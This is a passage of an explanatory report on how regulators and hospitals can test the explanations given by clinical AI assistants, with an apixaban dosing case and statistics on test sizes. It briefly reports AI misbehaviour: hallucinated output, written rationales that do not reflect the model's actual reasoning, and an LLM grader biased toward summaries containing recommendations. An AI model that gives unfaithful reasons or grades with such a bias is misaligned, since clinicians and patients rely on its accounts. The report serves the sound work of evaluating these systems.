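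| Later version: invented or false content | 0 of 436 (0%) | 23 of 436 (5.3%) |
| Later version: no answer | 5 of 436 (1.1%) | 3 of 436 (0.7%) |

The result is encouraging, but the comparison favoured SmartGuideline because the questions came from the same guidelines and drug information that it searches. Only seven of ChatGPT's 23 faulty answers contained a factual error. Most of the others had correct content that didn't match the source, or cited the wrong guideline. Finding no errors in 436 answers is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.7%.

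The evaluation counted an omission only when the system failed to answer. It didn't measure whether an answer left out an important warning or medical test, although omissions of this kind made up most of the severe errors that Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues found in AI advice. Some failures depended on how the question was worded. SmartGuideline could list the "signs that indicate need for referral" for venous leg ulcers, but it gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria".

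AutoMedica then scored the risk by multiplying likelihood by severity. It gave invented content in SmartGuideline the lowest severity score because it had found none. That is a mistake, since an invented dose would be just as dangerous from SmartGuideline as from ChatGPT. Finding no invented content should lower only the likelihood score.

AutoMedica tested repeatability by asking SmartGuideline 1,000 questions ten times each. The answers were 94% to 97% similar in meaning by two automated measures, and the MHRA reports that most differences were in phrasing. Similarity scores can miss a changed dose or reason, so a clinical test should count those changes separately.

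AutoMedica also asked 19 trainee general practitioners to try the product. Of those who rated its explanations, 83% judged the explainability moderate or strong. These ratings measure whether explanations seem adequate to readers. The study set no threshold for how much explanation a clinician needs.

**OncoFlow** prepares cases for the specialist meetings that decide on cancer treatment. It extracts facts from medical reports and matches them to guidelines. Its developer used 12,000 reports about breast cancer patients at a London hospital trust to test whether rule-based software, which is simpler and more explainable, would perform worse than language models. It performed so poorly that it wasn't a realistic alternative. The final language-model version extracted facts with up to 90% accuracy.

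The team explained OncoFlow's output by using SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input affects the output, and by having the model write out its reasoning. SHAP ranked distant metastasis (cancer that has spread to other organs) and HER2 status (a tumour marker that guides drug choice) as the most influential inputs.

The team could have compared the two to test whether the written reasoning was faithful, but the published case doesn't mention such a comparison. It concludes that the reasoning gave insight into the model's logic, although the team hadn't shown that it did.

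The MHRA recommends encouraging retrieval in its guidance, partly because SmartGuideline, which retrieved guidelines, produced no hallucinations. OncoFlow also retrieved guidelines, but 3.4% of its output was hallucinated, which is a reason not to treat retrieval as sufficient by itself.

In a survey of 16 clinicians, 12 rated understanding the AI's reasoning as extremely important, and only one was comfortable accepting a recommendation without reasons. They wanted more detail for acute and high-risk decisions, when they have the least time to read it. The FDA draws the opposite conclusion from that lack of time.

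The other two cases concern ways of checking AI. Philips had a language model grade summaries of 70 radiology reports and asked two radiologists to review the grades. The radiologists disagreed with 22% of its judgements on whether a summary was grounded in the report and 35% on completeness. The model also gave higher grades to summaries that contained recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were appropriate. A hospital that uses a model to grade explanations would need to check for similar biases.

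Newton's Tree tested a dashboard that tracks how often staff agree with software that reads chest X-rays. Interim results from two hospitals suggested over-reliance at one of them, with fatigue and time pressure among the causes. Agreement alone can't prove over-reliance, because staff should agree with the software when it is right. But a sudden rise in agreement could prompt a hospital to review cases, which is more practical than asking clinicians to stay aware of automation bias.

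A second phase covered seven more products and ended in March 2026. The companies carried out all the testing and analysis themselves, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*. These results help a regulator decide what to ask for, but they aren't independent evidence that the products are safe.

### The National Commission's plans

The MHRA set up the independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on new rules. The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. The government accepted all of them on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026).

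The National Commission's main proposals, as summarised in the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), are staged authorisation, monitoring throughout a product's life, public safety information and stronger enforcement powers. Under staged authorisation, a new model would start under close supervision and be allowed wider use if its results supported it. The Commission also wants more transparency for the people who use devices. In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026), HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, welcomes another recommendation, that the MHRA advise manufacturers on human factors in design and testing. That guidance would be a suitable place to require tests of whether explanations help clinicians catch errors.

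None of this has changed the law yet. Robinson (2026) reports in *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* that the MHRA's first draft guidance, on managing changes to AI devices after release, was due by December 2026, and that a plan for carrying out all 44 recommendations is due by spring 2027. Monitoring devices throughout their life could detect wrong advice, but it would detect unfaithful or unsupported reasons only if someone records and checks those reasons.

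### The World Health Organization's guidance

The World Health Organization (WHO) published non-binding guidance on large multi-modal models in January 2024. The term covers generative models that can take in text, images or other data, including those behind today's chatbots. The guidance builds on six principles from 2021, including that AI should be transparent and explainable. Under that principle, an explanation should suit the person receiving it, so a patient and a regulator may need different ones.

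WHO recommends that developers design models for well-defined tasks, with the accuracy and reliability those tasks need, and that governments assign a regulator to assess and approve models for health care. For models in large-scale use, it also recommends mandatory audits by independent third parties after release, with results published for each group of users.

WHO warns about false or incomplete statements and about automation bias, but it sets no standard for citations and gives no method for testing a model's reasons. In its 2021 principles, it also recognises that making a model more explainable may reduce its accuracy. In practice, the choice may be between an accurate model with a doubtful explanation and a transparent one that performs too badly to use, as with OncoFlow's rule-based software.

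### System, reasons or proof?

| Rules or guidance | Information about the system | Reasons for the individual output | Tests that the reasons are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU device regulation | Required | Not required | Only indirectly, if the manufacturer makes claims about them |
| EU AI Act | Required for high-risk systems from 2027 or 2028 | Output must be interpretable; those affected can demand an explanation for some Annex III uses | Not specified |
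| British device rules | Required | Not required | Not specified |
| WHO guidance | Recommended | Recommended as a general principle | Independent audits of the system, with no specific test of its reasons |

The FDA's recommendations are more specific about individual outputs, since they include showing how the logic applied to the patient. But they too omit a test of whether the advice and the stated reasons change as they should when a decisive fact changes. The EU has the clearest opportunity to add one, because standards bodies are still writing the technical standards for the AI Act. These could require developers to report the results of such a test.

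## How could a hospital show that explanations are good enough?

US, EU and British rules set no pass mark for a model's explanations, so a hospital that wants to rely on those explanations has to choose its own pass mark and defend it. It can do so with an assurance case, which breaks a main safety claim into sub-claims that would together establish it and gives evidence for each. Manufacturers in fields such as nuclear power, cars and health care have used assurance cases for over fifty years to show regulators that they meet standards, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025).

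For the apixaban assistant, the top claim might be "The assistant's doses and reasons are acceptably safe for our prescribers to use for adults with atrial fibrillation, under the US label." The limits on use, prescribers, patients and label narrow what the hospital has to prove. One sub-claim might be that the assistant reads the patient's facts correctly, with a comparison against 300 charts as evidence. A reviewer can then challenge the case by doubting the evidence for a sub-claim or by describing a patient for whom every sub-claim is true but the advice is still dangerous.

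People preparing an assurance case can also look only for evidence that the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Contractors had finished the aircraft's safety case a year earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A hospital could make the same mistake with an assistant that its doctors already use and like, so the reviewers should not be the people who want to buy it.

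### What existing schemes ask for

England comes closest to requiring assurance cases for clinical software. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that DCB0129 requires manufacturers of health IT systems to manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0160 covers the organisations that use the systems. The safety documents include a safety case report and a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and how the organisation controls it. The NHS advises against adopting technology that does not meet the standards.

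A hospital could enter "right dose, false reason" in its hazard log, but neither standard requires it to test for this. NHS England acknowledges that the standards don't adequately address newer technologies such as AI, and all 11 of its focus groups in 2025 identified AI governance as a gap. One reason, according to Patient Safety Learning's *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* (2025), is that the standards assume software behaves consistently. NHS bodies currently have to "have regard to" the standards, but recent changes in the law would allow a revised version to require compliance, including from suppliers.

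American guidance is broader. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* (2025) is joint guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems, technology companies and patient organisations. It has seven elements, including governance, monitoring and staff training. It advises hospitals to ask vendors how they validated a tool and whether they will test it on a representative local sample. It also advises hospitals to arrange to be told about model updates, which might call for an unplanned performance check. The introduction lists the "black box" problem among the risks of AI, but none of the seven elements includes a test of explanations.

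CHAI (2026) followed up on 27 May 2026 with playbooks covering eight areas of governance, such as risk assessment and supplier management. The Joint Commission followed a week later with a voluntary certification for hospitals. It assesses a hospital's governance, safeguards and monitoring but doesn't validate individual AI products, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. A certified hospital could therefore use an assistant whose explanations nobody has tested.

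The most specific American document is CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for clinical decision support, released in December 2025. It covers language models that retrieve medical sources and display them for clinicians to verify. It suggests benchmarks of at least 90% agreement with specialty guidelines, 100% verifiable citations and hallucinations in fewer than 5% of answers linked to references. It also recommends testing the models with incomplete, confusing and deliberately misleading questions, and counting how often clinicians override advice for safety reasons.

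CHAI doesn't tie these percentages to the harm an error could do. Agreement of 90% may be reasonable where guidelines leave room for judgement, but for apixaban it would allow one wrong dose in ten. The framework has no test of whether the stated reasons drove the advice, or of whether the advice stays the same after a harmless rewording. According to CHAI (2025), the work group's leaders included companies that sell such tools, among them Elsevier and Wolters Kluwer, and hospitals such as the Mayo Clinic. The companies know the products well but have an interest in benchmarks their products can meet.

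*Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, sets out a procedure for building the assurance case. Its six stages cover the system's scope, safety requirements, data, model training, verification and deployment, and each ends in a written argument with supporting evidence. Developers have to trace every requirement to a hazard in the wider system, whereas CHAI's percentages are not linked to hazards.

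The York team designed the method for models that a developer trains for a particular task. A hospital that buys an assistant built on another company's model usually can't supply the evidence about data and training. The method also has no specific requirement for explanations. In *The role of explainability in assuring safety of machine learning in healthcare* (2022), Jia and colleagues, also at York, studied software that advises when to take a patient off a ventilator. They concluded that explanation methods can add useful evidence to a safety case but can't establish safety by themselves.

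Published studies could supply some of a hospital's evidence if they describe what they tested. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar et al., 2025) provides a checklist of 19 main items. Researchers should report the model's version, its prompts and settings, the consistency of its outputs and the results of any update. The checklist has no item on whether explanations are faithful. Gallifant and colleagues also stress that it doesn't measure a study's quality, so a badly designed test can meet every item.

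Many studies leave out basic details. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* reviewed eight studies of cancer chatbots. None reported its prompts in full, and only one mentioned a reporting guideline for language models. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied the TRIPOD-LLM checklist to studies of kidney care and found that they often omitted details of the model and prompts. Without the model version and prompt, a hospital can't tell whether a published result applies to the product it is buying.

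### A worked case for the apixaban assistant

Suppose a US hospital wants to use an assistant that reads the chart, retrieves the apixaban label and recommends a dose with reasons. The table gives a test for each of five sub-claims. The pass marks are illustrative and don't come from any published standard.

| Sub-claim | Test | Illustrative pass mark | Retest when |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient facts are correct | Pharmacists compare the facts in the explanation with the charts of 300 patients | No error or omission that could change the dose | The record system or laboratory feed changes |
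| The sources support the claims | Pharmacists read the cited passage beside each claim in 300 answers | No unsupported claim about doses or dangers; lesser unsupported claims in at most 8 answers | The label or the search software changes |
| The evidence applies to the patient | The assistant answers 300 cases that need another rule or a warning, such as a leg clot or an interacting drug | It never applies the wrong rule or omits the warning | The hospital adds a clinic, patient group or use |
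| The advice is stable | Testers submit each of 300 cases unchanged, reworded, in other units and with a colleague's wrong opinion | The dose never changes; the main reasons change in at most 8 cases | The prompt or settings change |
| The reasons respond to the facts | In 300 cases, testers move facts across a threshold so that the correct dose changes | The dose always changes correctly; the reasons fail to follow in at most 8 cases | The prompt or settings change |

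For the first test, a hospital could also measure how accurately the software extracts drugs, doses and laboratory results, as CHAI's framework for searching health records does. The last test should include some cases that meet all three dose criteria. In those cases, testers should change two facts at once, because changing only one would leave two criteria met, which is still enough for the lower dose.

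The hospital applies the strict thresholds to errors that could lead to the current patient receiving the wrong dose. It tolerates a few wrong explanations for a correct dose because they are less urgent, though they can mislead a doctor about the next patient.

The hospital can judge whether the strict mark is strict enough by estimating the harm it would allow. Even with no failures in 300 cases, the true failure rate could be about 1%, as the next part explains. If prescribers ask about 3,000 patients a year, they would get 30 wrong recommendations. If prescribers follow 30% of wrong advice, as radiologists did in the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, nine patients a year would get the wrong dose. If a wrong dose causes two extra strokes or major bleeds per 100 patients a year, those nine patients would suffer about one extra event every five or six years. Events would become more frequent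 if nobody corrected the doses, because nine more patients would start on a wrong dose each year.

The hospital should compare the assistant's error rate with that of current prescribing. In the ORBIT-AF II registry of US patients with atrial fibrillation, Steinberg and colleagues (2016) found that about 13% of those on newer anticoagulants such as apixaban were taking a dose that didn't match the label. Some of their doctors may have had good reasons. Even so, an assistant that was wrong for 1% of patients would probably prevent more dosing errors than it caused.

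The hospital should repeat all five tests whenever the underlying model changes, because any of the results could change. Vendors can update a model without announcing it, so the contract should require notice. The hospital could also run 50 new cases a week to detect a rise in failures. If the failure rate had risen to 5%, a week's cases would have a 92% chance of including at least one failure. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance would be only 39%, so the weekly check can't replace the full tests.

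Apixaban is an easy example because a short program can calculate the label dose. The hospital could use such a program to check the assistant's doses in thousands of invented cases, leaving pharmacists free to check the reasons. It could also reasonably let the program choose the dose and limit the language model to finding the facts in the chart. Most questions that clinicians ask cannot be answered by a simple rule, so specialists would have to agree on the right answer to every test case, and each case would cost far more.

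### How many test cases are enough?

If a system's true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%. For 300 cases,

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%.

A handy approximation is 3/*n*. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, a hospital would need about 3,000 cases without a failure. Any failures raise the limit:

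| Failures in 300 independent cases | True failure rate could be as high as (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% |
| 8 | 4.8% |

A small test that allows no failures will reject many good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 0.2% would fail at least one of 300 cases 45% of the time. A test of 1,000 cases that allows up to four failures also keeps the limit below 1%, and the same system would pass it about 95% of the time. The larger test costs more but is fairer to the vendor.

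Repeated attempts make a pass less convincing. A system with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the 300-case test, but if the vendor can try ten times with new cases, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 40%. Reusing the old cases is worse, since the vendor can fix those particular errors without fixing others. The hospital should keep its test cases secret and record every attempt.

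The calculation also assumes that one failure doesn't make another more likely. Suppose the hospital writes 30 patient cases and rewords each in ten ways. If a model misreads a patient's kidney function in one version, it will probably do so in others. Allaf and Ozcan found this kind of clustering when serious errors by several models fell on the same questions. Statisticians correct for it with the design effect:

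design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of cases in each cluster, and *ρ* measures how alike their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ten versions of each patient and a *ρ* of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. The 300 cases count as about 55, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 5%. To get back to 1%, the hospital would need 1,650 cases, or 165 patients in ten versions each. If all ten versions always passed or failed together, the original 300 cases would count as 30, and the upper limit would be 9.5%.

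If a test finds no failures, the hospital can't use it to estimate how strongly failures cluster, so it has to assume a value or take one from earlier tests. The safest choice is to count patients instead of prompts. The stability test in the table does this by counting all versions of one case as a single result.

Cases can also cluster by clinician. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) planned a trial of a language model in Kenyan clinics and assumed a design effect of 1.5, because patients who see the same practitioner get similar care. At that value, a hospital would need 450 cases to match 300 independent ones.

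Three hundred ordinary patients may also include very few difficult cases. If 5% have severe kidney impairment, the sample contains about 15 such patients. Finding no failures among those 15 is compatible with a failure rate of 18% in that group. The official labels disagree for these patients, so the hospital should test them as a separate group of 300.

### Why passing all five tests isn't enough

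Suppose the chart of an 82-year-old with a creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL gives her weight as 66 kg, but she has lost weight since it was recorded and now weighs 58 kg. The assistant recommends 5 mg because, according to the chart, she meets only the age criterion. Its facts match the chart, the label supports the rule, the rule applies to her condition, the advice is stable, and it would change if someone entered the new weight. All five sub-claims hold, but she gets twice the recommended dose. The hospital's case therefore needs a sixth sub-claim, that the chart is up to date. The hospital might support it by having the assistant refuse to recommend a dose when the last recorded weight is more than six months old.

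The failures can also add up. If each of the five tests leaves room for a 1% failure rate, and the failures affect different patients, up to 5% of patients could receive a faulty answer. Showing that the total is below 1% with separate tests would take at least 1,500 cases per test. The hospital would need fewer cases if it ran every test on the same 300 patients and counted a patient as a failure if any part went wrong. If no patient failed, the upper limit on the combined failure rate would be 1%. This would also catch errors between steps, such as when the assistant reads a creatinine value in µmol/L correctly but then compares it with the threshold in mg/dL.

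None of the five tests includes a prescriber, and people using a model may do worse than the model alone. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public. Models working alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a group without them. Clinicians would presumably describe a case better and recognise good advice more often, but the hospital still needs evidence that its own prescribers read the explanations and reject the wrong ones.

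Testing whether explanations help prescribers reject wrong advice is cheaper than testing whether they improve patients' health. The hospital could show prescribers the assistant's advice for simulated patients, with some doses deliberately wrong, and randomly assign each prescriber to see the advice with or without reasons. Detecting a rise from 60% to 75% in the share of wrong doses rejected would take about 150 wrong recommendations in each group, before allowing for clustering by prescriber.

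### Should hospitals require explanations at all?

Some scholars think this effort would be better spent on proving that the advice works. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and that researchers are still not certain why lithium stabilises mood. Medical theories about why treatments work have often been wrong. London therefore gives priority to evidence that a system is accurate and reliable for a well-defined task.

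The history of heart drugs supports London's argument. Doctors used to prescribe drugs to suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack, because patients with these extra beats were more likely to die. The reasoning was clear and convincing, but in a trial published in 1989, two of the drugs more than doubled the death rate.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care*, doubt that current methods can explain individual decisions reliably. A heatmap can show which part of an X-ray influenced a model but not what the model detected there, and doctors tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked for. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommend thorough validation instead, though they consider explanations useful to developers and auditors looking for faults. They wrote before clinicians used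 chatbots. Unlike a heatmap, a written rationale describes what the model supposedly detected, but the hint experiments show that this description can be false.

Others argue that patients are owed more than good results. *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* (Bjerring and Busch, 2021) argues that doctors who can't understand a system's recommendation can't give patients the information they need to make an informed choice. A patient on half the usual dose of apixaban may ask why, and whether the dose will change if she gains weight. Knowing that the assistant is right for 99% of patients doesn't answer either question.

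But the doctor can answer both from the label without knowing how the software works. So where a published rule exists, the argument supports requiring sound reasons more than requiring faithful ones.

London's comparison with drugs also has a weakness, because aspirin today contains the same substance as it did in past trials, whereas a vendor may replace a language model several times a year. Evidence of good outcomes is a fair substitute for explanations only if it comes from the version in use.

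### What outcome trials have found

The trial by Agweyu and colleagues is the strongest evidence so far on patients' health. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma) in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics to work with or without a system based on GPT-4o. The system read their notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and missed diagnoses.

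Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the system and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between practitioners and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the system, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. A modest benefit is possible, but the trial doesn't establish one.

The practitioners with the system wrote better notes, and their odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan were 1.7 times those of practitioners without it. But they could copy the system's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than in the care.

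A panel of family doctors reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red signal. They judged 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 91.8% definitely or mostly safe. Practitioners followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these visits, and the panel judged that 71.6% of the practitioners' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Since most of the advice was good, ignoring it was probably the more common mistake. The trial didn't compare advice with and without reasons, so it can't show whether better explanations would have helped.

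Agweyu and colleagues describe the assistance as safe but add that finding no difference in serious events doesn't prove equal safety. The trial had 33 such events, including six deaths, and detecting modest differences in events that rare could require more than 100,000 patients. They also regard their results as a benchmark for one point in time, because performance depends on the model version. The version they tested dates from May 2025, and the trial was published in June 2026.

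An earlier study in the same network of clinics found clearer benefits, but it measured errors in care. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom and colleagues at OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs the clinics, compared about 40,000 visits with and without a nearly identical system. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the system made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients' own reports of recovery didn't differ significantly. The organisations that built and used the system ran the study, which is a reason to give the later trial more weight.

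A trial of this size would miss the failures that the five tests are meant to detect. If an assistant were wrong for 1% of patients and prescribers followed 30% of the wrong advice, about 14 of 4,500 patients would get a wrong dose. If wrong doses caused two extra strokes or bleeds per 100 patients a year, there would probably be no extra stroke or bleed among those 14 patients in a full year of follow-up. The tests, however, can't show that patients do better with the assistant than without it.

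London's standard is therefore the right one for deciding whether an assistant is worth using, but no trial is likely to meet it before the vendor changes the model. Until a trial meets it, the hospital depends on prescribers to catch errors, and the reasons on the screen affect whether they catch them, so the hospital should test any reasons it displays. If an assistant's doses pass testing but its reasons fail, the hospital can hide the model's rationale and show the drug label's dosing rule beside the patient's age, weight and creatinine.
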